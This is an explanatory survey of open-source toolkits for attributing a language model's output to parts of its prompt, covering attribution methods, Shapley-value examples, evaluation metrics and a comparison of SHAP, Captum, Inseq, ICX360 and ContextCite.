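# Open-source toolkits for explaining how language models use their prompts

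## What it means to explain an output by its prompt

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to produce a particular output. The input, or prompt, usually contains instructions and a question. It often also contains context, which is text for the model to work from, such as documents, examples or earlier conversation. An attribution method divides the prompt into units, ranging in size from tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to whole documents. It then gives each unit an attribution score, a number representing how much that unit influenced the output. The main open-source libraries that implement such methods are SHAP, Captum, Inseq, ContextCite and IBM's ICX360.

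In a typical case, someone gives a model a handful of news articles, asks a question about them and gets back a fluent paragraph. They then want to know which passage the answer came from without having to reread every article. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from this situation and lists what the reader might want to know: whether the articles ground the answer, whether the model misinterpreted them, or whether it made something up.

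Asking a model to cite its sources is an easy but unreliable way to explain its answer, because the model generates the citations too and can cite a passage that played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test of this kind and got a lower figure, roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

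Asking the model which parts of its prompt mattered is also risky. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a grade-school maths problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the edit would change its answer, each model said no. Training improved such predictions, but a stronger model could sometimes predict a weaker model's behaviour better than the weaker model could, so the skill may come more from general knowledge of language models than from introspection.

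The toolkits run a separate procedure after the model has answered. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) classifies the resulting explanations as post hoc and local. "Local" means each one covers a single output for a single prompt. A user who learns that sentence 12 of a prompt drove an answer about a merger still knows little about how the model will handle a different question.

### From a response to a number

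Attribution methods need a quantity that moves when the prompt changes. The way language models write supplies one. A model generates its response token by token: at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and one token follows. The probability of the whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the usual practice is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

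$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response. If a three-token response has step probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 (invented figures), its probability is 0.36 and its log probability is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22, or about −1.02. Log probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the response is more likely.

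A perturbation is any changed version of the prompt. To measure its effect, the procedure keeps the original response word for word and recomputes that response's log probability under the new prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that having the model write a new answer and scoring that would address a different question. To score a single sentence of the response, the procedure adds up the log probabilities of only that sentence's tokens and treats the earlier part of the response as given.

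In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) divide the sum by the number of tokens. When a model returns only text, they have it answer each perturbed prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the old one with a scalarizer, a function that turns output text into a number.

The model's own earlier tokens are also part of its input, which can make attributions misleading. Nguyen gives the example of a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. When the model reaches the last word of "Le chien est noir", the preceding French words are strong predictors of "noir", so a method that can credit any earlier token will give them much of the credit, even though the user wanted to know about "black". On 120 trivia-style questions put to a small open model, the generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution when they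 were eligible for it, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question itself. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such a result as a measure of the prompt's influence. The remedy is to hold the response fixed and score only the prompt's units.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports a statement, whether or not the model used it. Contributive attribution finds the text that caused the model to produce the statement. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied it to the context.

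Corroborative and contributive methods differ most clearly when the model misreads something. Suppose an article contains the sentence "The museum, founded in 1987, moved to its present building in 2003", and the model answers that the museum was founded in 2003. A corroborative search finds nothing in the article that supports this answer. A contributive method should rank the museum sentence first, since without it the model would have had no reason to write 2003. That result is more useful to someone trying to work out what went wrong.

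A source can also support an answer without contributing much to it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a popular data-analysis library. The page supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the page changes little, and the page's contributive score can fall close to zero.

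A corroborative result does not depend on which model wrote the sentence, because the same sources would support it regardless. A contributive result is specific to one model, and it is not evidence of truth, because a false sentence in the context can have a very high score.

### Three ways to get a score

What a method can do depends on its access to the model. Black-box methods need only the model's outputs, while white-box methods also need its internals. Wei and colleagues divide black-box methods into those that need only the output text and those that also need the probabilities of the output tokens, which some commercial services don't reveal. They divide white-box methods into those that use gradients and those that use attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

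The most direct approach is to remove text and watch the output. A perturbation that removes units is an ablation. Write $N$ for the full set of units and $v(S)$ for the log probability of the original response when only the units in $S$ remain. Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn and records the drop:

$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Deleting one unit at a time takes $n$ extra runs of the model for a context of $n$ units. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reverse procedure, keeping one unit and deleting the rest, can miss units that matter only in combination. If one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely, so both get low scores even though the answer needs both.

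A second approach is to remove many different combinations of units and fit a simple model to the results. This is the idea of LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers. LIME describes each perturbed input as a row of ones and zeros, with $z_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is still there and 0 if it is gone. It runs the black-box model on each version, then looks for weights that predict the results:

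$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The function $\pi$ counts versions closer to the original more heavily, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, in practice by limiting the number of nonzero weights. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

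A third approach, available only to white-box methods, uses gradients. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient is the slope of the response's log probability with respect to those numbers, so a steep slope means that a small change to the embedding would change the probability a lot. Wang and colleagues describe a common method that sums the absolute values of the slopes for each token, then sums the token scores in each sentence. This method doesn't require removing any text, but they found that the gradient was noisy and the results were weaker than those of the better removal methods. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the scores don't distinguish text that made the response more likely from text that made it less likely.

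A more careful variant, Integrated Gradients, follows the slope along a straight path from a blank input $x^0$ to the real one, with $f$ as the number to explain:

$$A_i = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For smooth functions, these scores add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the blank one. Nguyen found that this guarantee became unreliable on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path, which makes the function non-smooth.

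### The Shapley value

Removal scores have a weakness when units overlap, and the standard remedy is the Shapley value from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among players who contributed different amounts. Here the players are units of the prompt and the proceeds are the log probability of the response. Units are added to an empty context one at a time, and a unit's Shapley value is the increase in log probability when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

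An equivalent formula runs over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what unit $i$ adds to a context that already holds the units in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

An example with invented numbers shows why anyone bothers. A context has three sentences. A and B state the same fact, and C is irrelevant. The answer's log probability is −1 if A or B is present and −6 otherwise, a gap of 5 that makes the answer about 148 times more likely with the fact than without it. Under leave-one-out, deleting A changes nothing because B is still there, and deleting B changes nothing because A is still there. Both score zero, the same as C. The Shapley value looks at all six orders:

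| Order of arrival | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.5** | **0** |

A and B get 2.5 each and C gets zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, make the same point in general terms. When two inputs play an identical role and the model needs only one, leave-one-out assigns both zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero. As the table shows, this happens because leave-one-out considers only the orders in which a unit arrives last. Its zero correctly indicates that the response would survive the loss of that one sentence, but a user who takes it to mean that the sentence did not matter will discard both copies and lose the answer.

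The table also illustrates several properties that define the Shapley value. A unit that never changes anything gets zero, units with identical effects get identical scores, and the scores sum to the full gap between having all the context and having none (here 5). In the SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among explanations that are sums of per-unit scores, only the Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give absent inputs a score of zero, and never lower an input's score when its contribution grows. They also showed that LIME's regression recovers the Shapley values with one choice of weights $\pi$ and no penalty $\Omega$.

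Even then, a sum of scores can describe the model poorly. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight subsets of the example, weighted equally, also gives A and B scores of 2.5 each. But it predicts a log probability of −2.25 when only one of them is present, while the true value is −1. When both are present, it predicts 0.25, which is impossible because a log probability cannot be above 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their own linear method fails in the same way when many sources repeat the same information.

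The other drawback is the amount of computation required, since three sentences have eight subsets but 30 have more than a billion. In practice, programs average over a random sample of orderings of the sentences. According to Wang and colleagues, a small sample gives mediocre scores, and a large one takes a great deal of computation for long contexts.

### Testing the scores

Different methods give different scores for the same response, so researchers need a way to compare their faithfulness, or how well the scores match what drives the model's output. Three common tests all remove or alter text and check the effect. Trinh and colleagues consider this a limitation when the model already has the text's information without it.

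The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring units together and measures how far the response's log probability falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those $k$ units. A bigger drop is better. In the example, the two top units by Shapley value are A and B, and removing both gives a drop of 5. Leave-one-out has a three-way tie, so its top two is a matter of luck, and two of the three possible pairs give a drop of zero. With $k = 1$ the test cannot separate the methods at all, because no single removal has any effect.

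The linear datamodeling score uses the whole set of scores. The tester draws random ablations and, for each one, adds up the scores of the remaining units to get the predicted effect. The tester then compares these predictions with the response's actual probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Over all eight subsets of the example, the Shapley values get about 0.82. Their score is below 1 because they wrongly predict a higher probability with two copies of the fact than with one. Leave-one-out gives the same total for every subset, so there is no ranking to correlate.

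A perturbation curve extends the top-$k$ idea to every $k$. The tester ranks the units from most to least important, perturbs more and more of them in that order, and plots how far the output moves from the original. A better ranking makes the curve climb faster. In the example, the order A, B, C gives drops of 0, 5 and 5, while the order A, C, B gives 0, 0 and 5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the percentage of tokens removed on the horizontal axis so that they can compare methods that divide the text into units of different sizes. They report the area under the curve up to 20%, which favours methods that find the influential text early.

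## What the toolkits contain: SHAP, Captum, Inseq and ICX360

SHAP, Captum, Inseq and ICX360 are free Python packages that implement these methods. SHAP and Captum began as tools for explaining classifiers and were later extended to text generation, while Inseq and ICX360 were designed for it from the start. The most important differences for someone choosing among them are which parts of the prompt get a score and whether each score applies to one token of the response or to the whole response.

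### SHAP

The SHAP library grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work on Shapley values. Its main method for language models, the partition explainer, reduces computation by trying far fewer combinations of tokens. SHAP's developers describe this as adding rules about coalitions, or groups of players, to the traditional Shapley value.

The explainer first arranges the prompt's tokens in a tree. It joins neighbouring tokens into small groups, beginning with fragments of the same word, and joins those into larger groups until one group holds the whole prompt. Then it works down the tree. It splits the prompt into its two main groups and runs the model with both, with only the left, with only the right and with neither, replacing missing text with a placeholder. The left group's credit is the average of what it adds when the right group is absent and when it is present. The explainer then splits the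 left group in two and repeats the comparison, once with the right group hidden and once with it visible. It does the same with the right group, and continues down to single tokens.

A prompt of 64 tokens has about 18 quintillion subsets, but the partition method needs only 2,732 runs of the model if its tree always splits groups in half. SHAP can stop well before that because it has a limited budget of runs. It splits the groups with the largest effects first, and if the budget runs out, it divides each unsplit group's credit evenly among its tokens. Neighbouring tokens may therefore have identical scores only because SHAP never tested them separately.

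Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, the partition method averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Game theorists call the result an Owen value. This restriction can change the scores. Suppose that sentences A, B and D all state the same fact, and that the response's log probability rises by 5 if the prompt contains at least one of them (invented numbers again). Their Shapley values are equal, at about 1.67 each. If the tree puts A and B in one group and D in another, A and B share 2.5, or 1.25 each, and D gets 2.5. D scores twice as high as A or B only because of its position in the prompt.

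Wei and colleagues explain that SHAP treats text generation as a series of classification problems, one for each response token. Every prompt token gets a separate score for every response token, so a 30-token summary of a 400-token article has 12,000 scores. This is handy for a question about a single name or figure, but much less convenient for finding out where a whole sentence came from.

Adding up each prompt token's scores across the response can give a misleading total, because SHAP scores the log odds of each response token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can change a lot even when the model is nearly certain. If a token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its log odds rise by 2.3, but its log probability rises by only about 0.01. Tokens that the model was going to write anyway, such as the second half of a long word, can therefore dominate the total. If SHAP scored log probabilities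 instead, the total would exactly equal the prompt token's score for the whole response, because a response's log probability is the sum over its tokens and Shapley values add up in the same way.

SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list few recent changes to this part of the library. Version 0.48.0, in June 2025, gave the partition explainer an option to use Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups nested within groups. It also added a separate CoalitionExplainer. Version 0.52.0, in May 2026, mostly rewrote the library's compiled code and fixed bugs, including one that displayed the wrong colours in text plots.

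### Captum

Captum is a library for explaining models built with PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. Its developers added support for language models in version 0.7.0, in December 2023. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe a perturbed input by a set $S$ of features to keep and a baseline $B$ that supplies the values of all the others:

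$$(X_S)_i = \begin{cases} X_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ B_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

To remove a unit, Captum replaces it with its baseline, which may be empty text or something else. The user can write the prompt as a template with slots. In the example that accompanied version 0.7.0, Captum's developers filled the slots with values such as "Dave" and "Palm Coast". Each slot gets one score, so the two words of "Palm Coast" are scored together, and the fixed text around the slots gets no score. A slot can also hold a whole sentence or document.

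The baseline determines what a score measures. With an empty baseline, the score for "Palm Coast" measures the effect of naming that town compared with naming none. With "Seattle" as the baseline, it measures the effect of naming Palm Coast instead of Seattle, which excludes the effect of anything the two have in common, such as being in the United States. Users can also use a mask to group several slots into one feature. If a name and the pronoun that refers to it are grouped, they change together and never clash in the prompts given to the model.

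By default, Captum explains the log probability of a target text. In its source code, the function that runs each perturbed prompt sums the log probabilities of the target tokens. For ablation and the Shapley methods, it returns both the total and the individual values, so the user gets one score per unit for the whole response as well as a grid like SHAP's. LIME and KernelSHAP (a regression that estimates Shapley values) provide scores only for the full target, according to Captum's reference documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*.

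The target can be the model's own response or any text the user supplies. For example, a user can ask which parts of a prompt made a refusal more likely, even if the model did not refuse. If the user supplies no target, Captum has the model generate one. By default, generation stops after 25 new tokens, so the explanation covers only about the first twenty words of a long answer.

Captum normally feeds the target to the model one token at a time, as it would be when the model generates text. It can instead process the prompt and target in a single pass, which is faster but may give slightly different probabilities.

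A separate class handles gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, and accepts tokens as units but not templates. When it calculates attributions for the fifth token of a response, it also scores the four response tokens before it. The code discards those scores and keeps only the ones for the prompt, in line with Nguyen's advice on avoiding the self-attribution fallacy. It adds up the signed values across each token's embedding to get one score per token, so the result can show that a token made the response less likely.

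Ablation, LIME and the Shapley methods need only probabilities from a model, but Captum's main language-model class requires the model to be loaded in PyTorch. A pull request (a proposed change to the code) in Captum's repository adds a class called RemoteLLMAttribution, which works with models on remote servers that return the log probabilities of tokens. It includes a connection to vLLM, a program for running language models on a server.

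Captum 0.8.0 came out in March 2025 and version 0.9.0 in April 2026, according to the *captum* page on piwheels, a Python package index. In version 0.8.0, Captum's developers added two gradient methods for language models and caching for the perturbation methods, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every target token. The package has a BSD licence, which allows commercial use. Version 0.9.0 requires at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3, according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Beginners can start with Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial that applies perturbation and gradient methods to a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

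### Inseq

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) introduced the Inseq library, pointing out that earlier work on explaining language models had focused on classification and largely overlooked generation. Inseq works with most text-generating models in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running open models. These include translation models, which read the source sentence with one network and write the translation with another.

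Inseq takes many of its methods from Captum and adds others. Its page on the Python package index PyPI, *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists twelve methods, of which seven use gradients, one attention and four perturbations. Not all of the perturbation methods delete text. Value zeroing, for example, leaves the prompt intact and zeroes out what a token passes to other tokens in the model's attention layers. This avoids giving the model a sentence with missing words, but it requires access to the model's internals.

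Inseq lets the user choose the attribution method separately from the number it explains, such as the probability of the next token, the model's uncertainty about it, or the difference in probability between two possible tokens. One of Inseq's examples is the sentence "The manager went home because he was sick", which the user contrasts with a version containing "she". An ordinary attribution for "he" would include the influence of any words that made a pronoun likely at that point, such as "because". Taking the difference between "he" and "she" removes much of that shared influence, so the scores better reflect why the model preferred one pronoun to the other.

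Inseq also has a command, `attribute-context`, that looks specifically for the influence of context. It implements PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), a procedure that Sarti and other researchers proposed in 2023 for machine translation. Many tokens in a response follow from grammar or from the words just before them, and scores for all of them would bury the interesting cases. PECoRe therefore begins by finding the response tokens that depend on the context. The model writes a response with the context in place, and the procedure then recomputes its predictions for each token without the context. One of Inseq's measures of the change is

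$$\log p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the context, $x$ is the rest of the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If "hospital" has a probability of 0.30 with the context and 0.02 without it, the difference is about 2.7. If "the" goes from 0.55 without the context to 0.60 with it, the difference is only about 0.09. (These figures are invented.)

PECoRe keeps the tokens with the largest changes. For each one, it finds what the model would have written without the context and applies an attribution method to the contrast between the two continuations. The highest-scoring context tokens are the ones that led the model to write what it did. In Inseq's example, the context is "George was sick yesterday" and the text to continue is "His colleagues asked him to come". A model with 135 million parameters mentions the hospital in its continuation, and PECoRe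 traces "hospital" back to "sick".

This first step saves the user from reading a full grid of scores, but PECoRe may skip a token that the model could also predict from its training, as in the pandas example.

Inseq 0.7.0, released in February 2026, added interactive visualisations and new aggregators (functions that merge scores), according to Gitpedia's *Inseq*. By November 2026 the current version was 0.7.1. The library's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

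### ICX360

IBM Research released ICX360 (In-Context Explainability 360) in November 2025. It contains three methods that members of the team had published separately. MExGen scores the parts of a long text, starting with large units and moving to smaller ones. CELL searches for a contrastive prompt, which is a slightly edited version of the original that changes the model's response in a relevant way. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the important words in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it is trained to refuse.

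Wei and colleagues organise the code into parts, several of which more than one method can use:

| Part | What it does | What ICX360 provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer | Runs an explanation method | CLIME and LSHAP for MExGen; CELL and mCELL for CELL; TokenHighlighter |
| Model wrapper | Connects the explainer to a language model | HFModel for all three methods; VLLMModel for MExGen and CELL |
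| Infiller | Writes replacement text | BART and T5 infillers for CELL |
| Scalarizer | Turns outputs into numbers | Two for MExGen; four for CELL |
| Segmenter | Divides the input into units | Sentences, phrases or words |
| Metric | Tests the attribution scores | Perturbation curves |

The model wrapper determines how much access an explainer has to the model. HFModel holds a Hugging Face model in memory, so even Token Highlighter, which needs gradients, can use it. VLLMModel sends prompts to a vLLM server in the OpenAI API format and receives outputs but no gradients, so it doesn't work with Token Highlighter.

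MExGen has two scalarizers, one for each kind of black-box access. One uses log probabilities, and the other compares response texts. CELL's four scalarizers use different criteria for an interesting edit. A user can look for a new response that is more or less preferable than the old one, contradicts it, breaks the logical link with it, or uses very different wording after few edits to the prompt.

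MExGen and CELL also differ in how they remove text from a prompt. By default, MExGen deletes a passage without replacing it, while CELL uses a smaller language model, BART or T5, to write a replacement. Deletion is the simpler test of what the passage contributed, but it can leave a prompt that reads oddly. A generated replacement reads more naturally, but the response may change as much because of the new words as because of the loss of the old ones.

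The segmenter uses spaCy, an open-source library for analysing text, to find sentences and words. It finds phrases with spaCy's dependency parser, which identifies the grammatical relations between words in a sentence. The toolkit's only evaluation class computes perturbation curves, so users who want the top-$k$ log-probability drop or the linear datamodeling score must write their own code.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ICX360 lacks attention-based explanations, which Inseq provides. They leave out mechanistic explanations, which describe the computation inside the model, because the toolkit explains outputs in terms of inputs. They suggest that a future version could score only the parts of the context that a user selects, which would help explain conversations. Captum's templates already allow something similar.

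### From prompt to coloured text

Wei and colleagues demonstrate MExGen on an eight-sentence news article about workers finding a human skull near Telford, England. The user first passes a language model and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to `HFModel`. The next step is to create a CLIME explainer, MExGen's version of LIME, with its scalarizer set to "prob" to use log probabilities. A single call to `explain_instance` with the article as its argument then generates the explanation.

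During that call, the model summarises the article and the toolkit stores the summary. The segmenter divides the article into units. CLIME then scores the units as LIME does, using the log probability of the stored summary as the value to explain. The call returns the summary, the units and their scores. The `color_units` function prints the article with each unit coloured by its score.

According to the summary, police investigating a skull on a motorway in Shropshire have found further remains. The article mentions Telford and West Mercia Police, but not Shropshire. The statement is correct because Telford is in Shropshire, which the model presumably learned in training. The coloured article cannot show this, because all of its scores go to text in the article. A reader has to compare the summary with the original to notice that "Shropshire" has no source there.

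ICX360 has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Inseq. Wei and colleagues tested it on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and advise users to have enough computing power, such as graphics processors. The repository's quick tests check only that the software's parts connect properly. To check whether the explanations are sensible, users have to run the example notebooks or a slower set of tests, which both use larger models.

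ICX360 has changed little since its release. In February 2026 its documentation covered installation only from source, and by March the repository also had instructions for installing it from PyPI. According to IBM's *In-Context Explainability 360 Toolkit*, the version in May 2026 was still 0.1.0 and contained the same three methods.

### Checking the published comparison

Wei and colleagues compare ICX360 with six alternatives. Besides the libraries already described, these include TextGenSHAP and GiLOT, two research methods that nobody had turned into toolkits. TextGenSHAP speeds up the estimation of Shapley values with a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. GiLOT uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two probability distributions are. All seven work with generative models, and the comparison rates them on four other features:

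| Toolkit or method | API access | Interpretable units | Contrastive explanations | Explains full generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICX360 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inseq | No | No | Yes | No |
| Captum | No | No | No | No |
| ContextCite | No | Yes | No | No |
| TextGenSHAP | No | No | No | No |
| GiLOT | No | No | No | No |

API access means the software can explain a model running on a server. Interpretable units are meaningful pieces of text, such as words or paragraphs, rather than tokens.

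The last column is wrong about Captum. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues write that Captum computes the log probability of the entire output sequence, as their own scalarizer does. The source code confirms this, and with LIME or KernelSHAP, Captum can explain only the full sequence. The entry for ContextCite is also wrong, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can attribute either a whole response or a selected statement within it.

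Captum also deserves a "yes" for interpretable units, because its templates let users define units of any size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who include several of ICX360's authors, describe Captum as accepting user-defined units. ICX360 is more convenient because its segmenter finds the units automatically, while Captum users have to mark them.

Inseq's "no" in the same column is harder to judge. Inseq scores tokens, but its aggregators can merge those scores into scores for larger units. Merging token scores can give a different result from removing a whole sentence and measuring the effect, for instance when the sentence states the same date twice. But Token Highlighter also scores tokens first, then averages them into scores for words, phrases and sentences. If that counts as using interpretable units, Inseq's merged scores should count too.

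The table's "no" for Captum under API access is questionable, because Captum has a RemoteLLMAttribution class. That class requires token probabilities, though, while ICX360 can also explain models that return only text. This is a bigger advantage than it appears in the table for users of commercial services that hide those probabilities.

The column on contrastive explanations combines two different features. Inseq contrasts two possible outputs for the same prompt, such as "he" and "she", and the user has to supply the alternative output. CELL contrasts two prompts and searches for the alternative prompt automatically. Inseq therefore does not show users how to reword a question to get a different answer, even though the column lists it as "yes".

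ICX360's row is accurate only for the toolkit as a whole, because none of its three methods has all the features listed. MExGen provides attribution scores but no contrastive prompts, CELL provides contrastive prompts but does not score the units of the original prompt, and Token Highlighter does not work through an API. A user with one particular problem will usually choose a single method, and so will not get every feature in the row.

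A list of features also cannot show which toolkit gives better explanations. Wei and colleagues cite a study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which found MExGen's modified LIME more effective than Captum's standard version when both could run the model the same number of times. Five of ICX360's nine authors also worked on that study, so an independent comparison would be useful.

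## Tracing a statement to its source sentences with ContextCite

ContextCite is smaller than the other four libraries and implements only one method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed the method to trace a statement in a model's response to the sentences in the context that led to it. The method is a variant of LIME that needs very few runs of the model. In the paper's main example, 32 runs are enough to explain an answer drawn from 98 sentences. It needs so few runs because it assumes that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up. The second assumption fails when the model has to combine facts, and later researchers have tried to address this limitation.

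### The algorithm

In the example, the context is Wikipedia's article on the climate of Antarctica. The question asks what the weather is like there in January, and Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, writes the answer. ContextCite then works in five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences. The question stays whole and appears in every version of the prompt.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, whatever happens to the others.
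3. Delete the remaining sentences, run the model on each shortened context and compute the probability $p$ of the original response.
4. Convert each probability to log odds with the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

For the last step, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights:

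$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - \sum_i w_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $m$ is the number of ablations, and $z_{ji}$ is 1 if ablation $j$ keeps sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $b$ is the predicted log odds with no context at all. The last term penalizes nonzero weights, so a sentence gets a nonzero score only if that score improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

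ContextCite uses log odds because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Log probabilities have no lower limit but can't exceed 0, which is why the least-squares fit to two copies of a fact could predict an impossible log probability of 0.25. Log odds have no limit in either direction. The choice hardly matters for long responses, which tend to have very low probabilities. At a probability of one in a million, for example, the log probability and log odds are both about −13.8. The choice matters more for a short phrase that the model is nearly certain to write.

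ContextCite draws all subsets with equal probability, whereas LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original and KernelSHAP favours subsets that are almost full or almost empty. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared KernelSHAP's weighting with their own, theirs found more influential sentences, especially with few ablations. A typical ablation is missing half the context, so a sentence's weight describes its average effect in half-empty contexts. This is slightly different from the effect of removing only that sentence from the full article. With unlimited ablations and no penalty, the weight would equal the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages over subsets instead of orders.

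In the Antarctica example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report weights of 58.1 and 33.9 for two sentences, one about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and one about monthly averages at McMurdo Station. The next highest weight is 3.06. Because the weights are in log odds, removing a sentence with a weight of 33.9 should divide the odds of the response by about 500 trillion. Factors this large are normal for a response of several sentences, because its exact wording is one of a vast number of possibilities. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so the linear model predicted the results well.

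The scores also help locate a mistake in the answer. Llama-3-8B wrote that January temperatures at McMurdo range from −26°C to −3°C, but according to the source sentence, the monthly averages range from −26°C in August to −3°C in January. As in the museum example, the source sentence got a high score even though the model misread it.

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. Some of the second sentence's score may therefore come from how its removal changes the meaning of the third.

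### Why so few ablations are enough

With 98 weights to estimate from 32 results, ordinary least squares would have infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly and would not single out one of them. LASSO produces solutions in which most weights are zero, which works if most sentences are irrelevant.

To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each sentence on its own and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For 95% of the statements in news summaries, the count was 11 or lower. For answers to questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles, it was 6 or lower, although the articles averaged 103 sentences. These counts may be too low, because deleting one copy of a repeated fact doesn't change the statement's probability.

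Each sentence is present in some ablations and absent from others. With 32 ablations, the chance that two given sentences have the same pattern of presence and absence is about one in four billion. If the response becomes likely whenever sentence 12 is present and unlikely whenever it is absent, few, if any, other sentences can explain the results equally well. The search becomes harder as more sentences contribute to the response, because their patterns overlap.

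A known result in statistics is that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences in the context and $k is the number of relevant ones. Doubling $k$ doubles the ablations needed, but doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences with $k$ fixed increases them by only 15%. So 32 ablations may be enough for a long article with two relevant sentences but too few for a short one with eleven.

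Sparsity is also weaker at the level of words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words on DROP, a dataset of questions that involve counting and arithmetic, and these scores predicted the effects of ablations less well than sentence scores did. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

### Explaining one phrase

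To explain part of a response, ContextCite uses only the probability of the selected words. Each run of the model already produces a probability for every token of the response, so ContextCite can explain another phrase by fitting another small regression, without running the model again.

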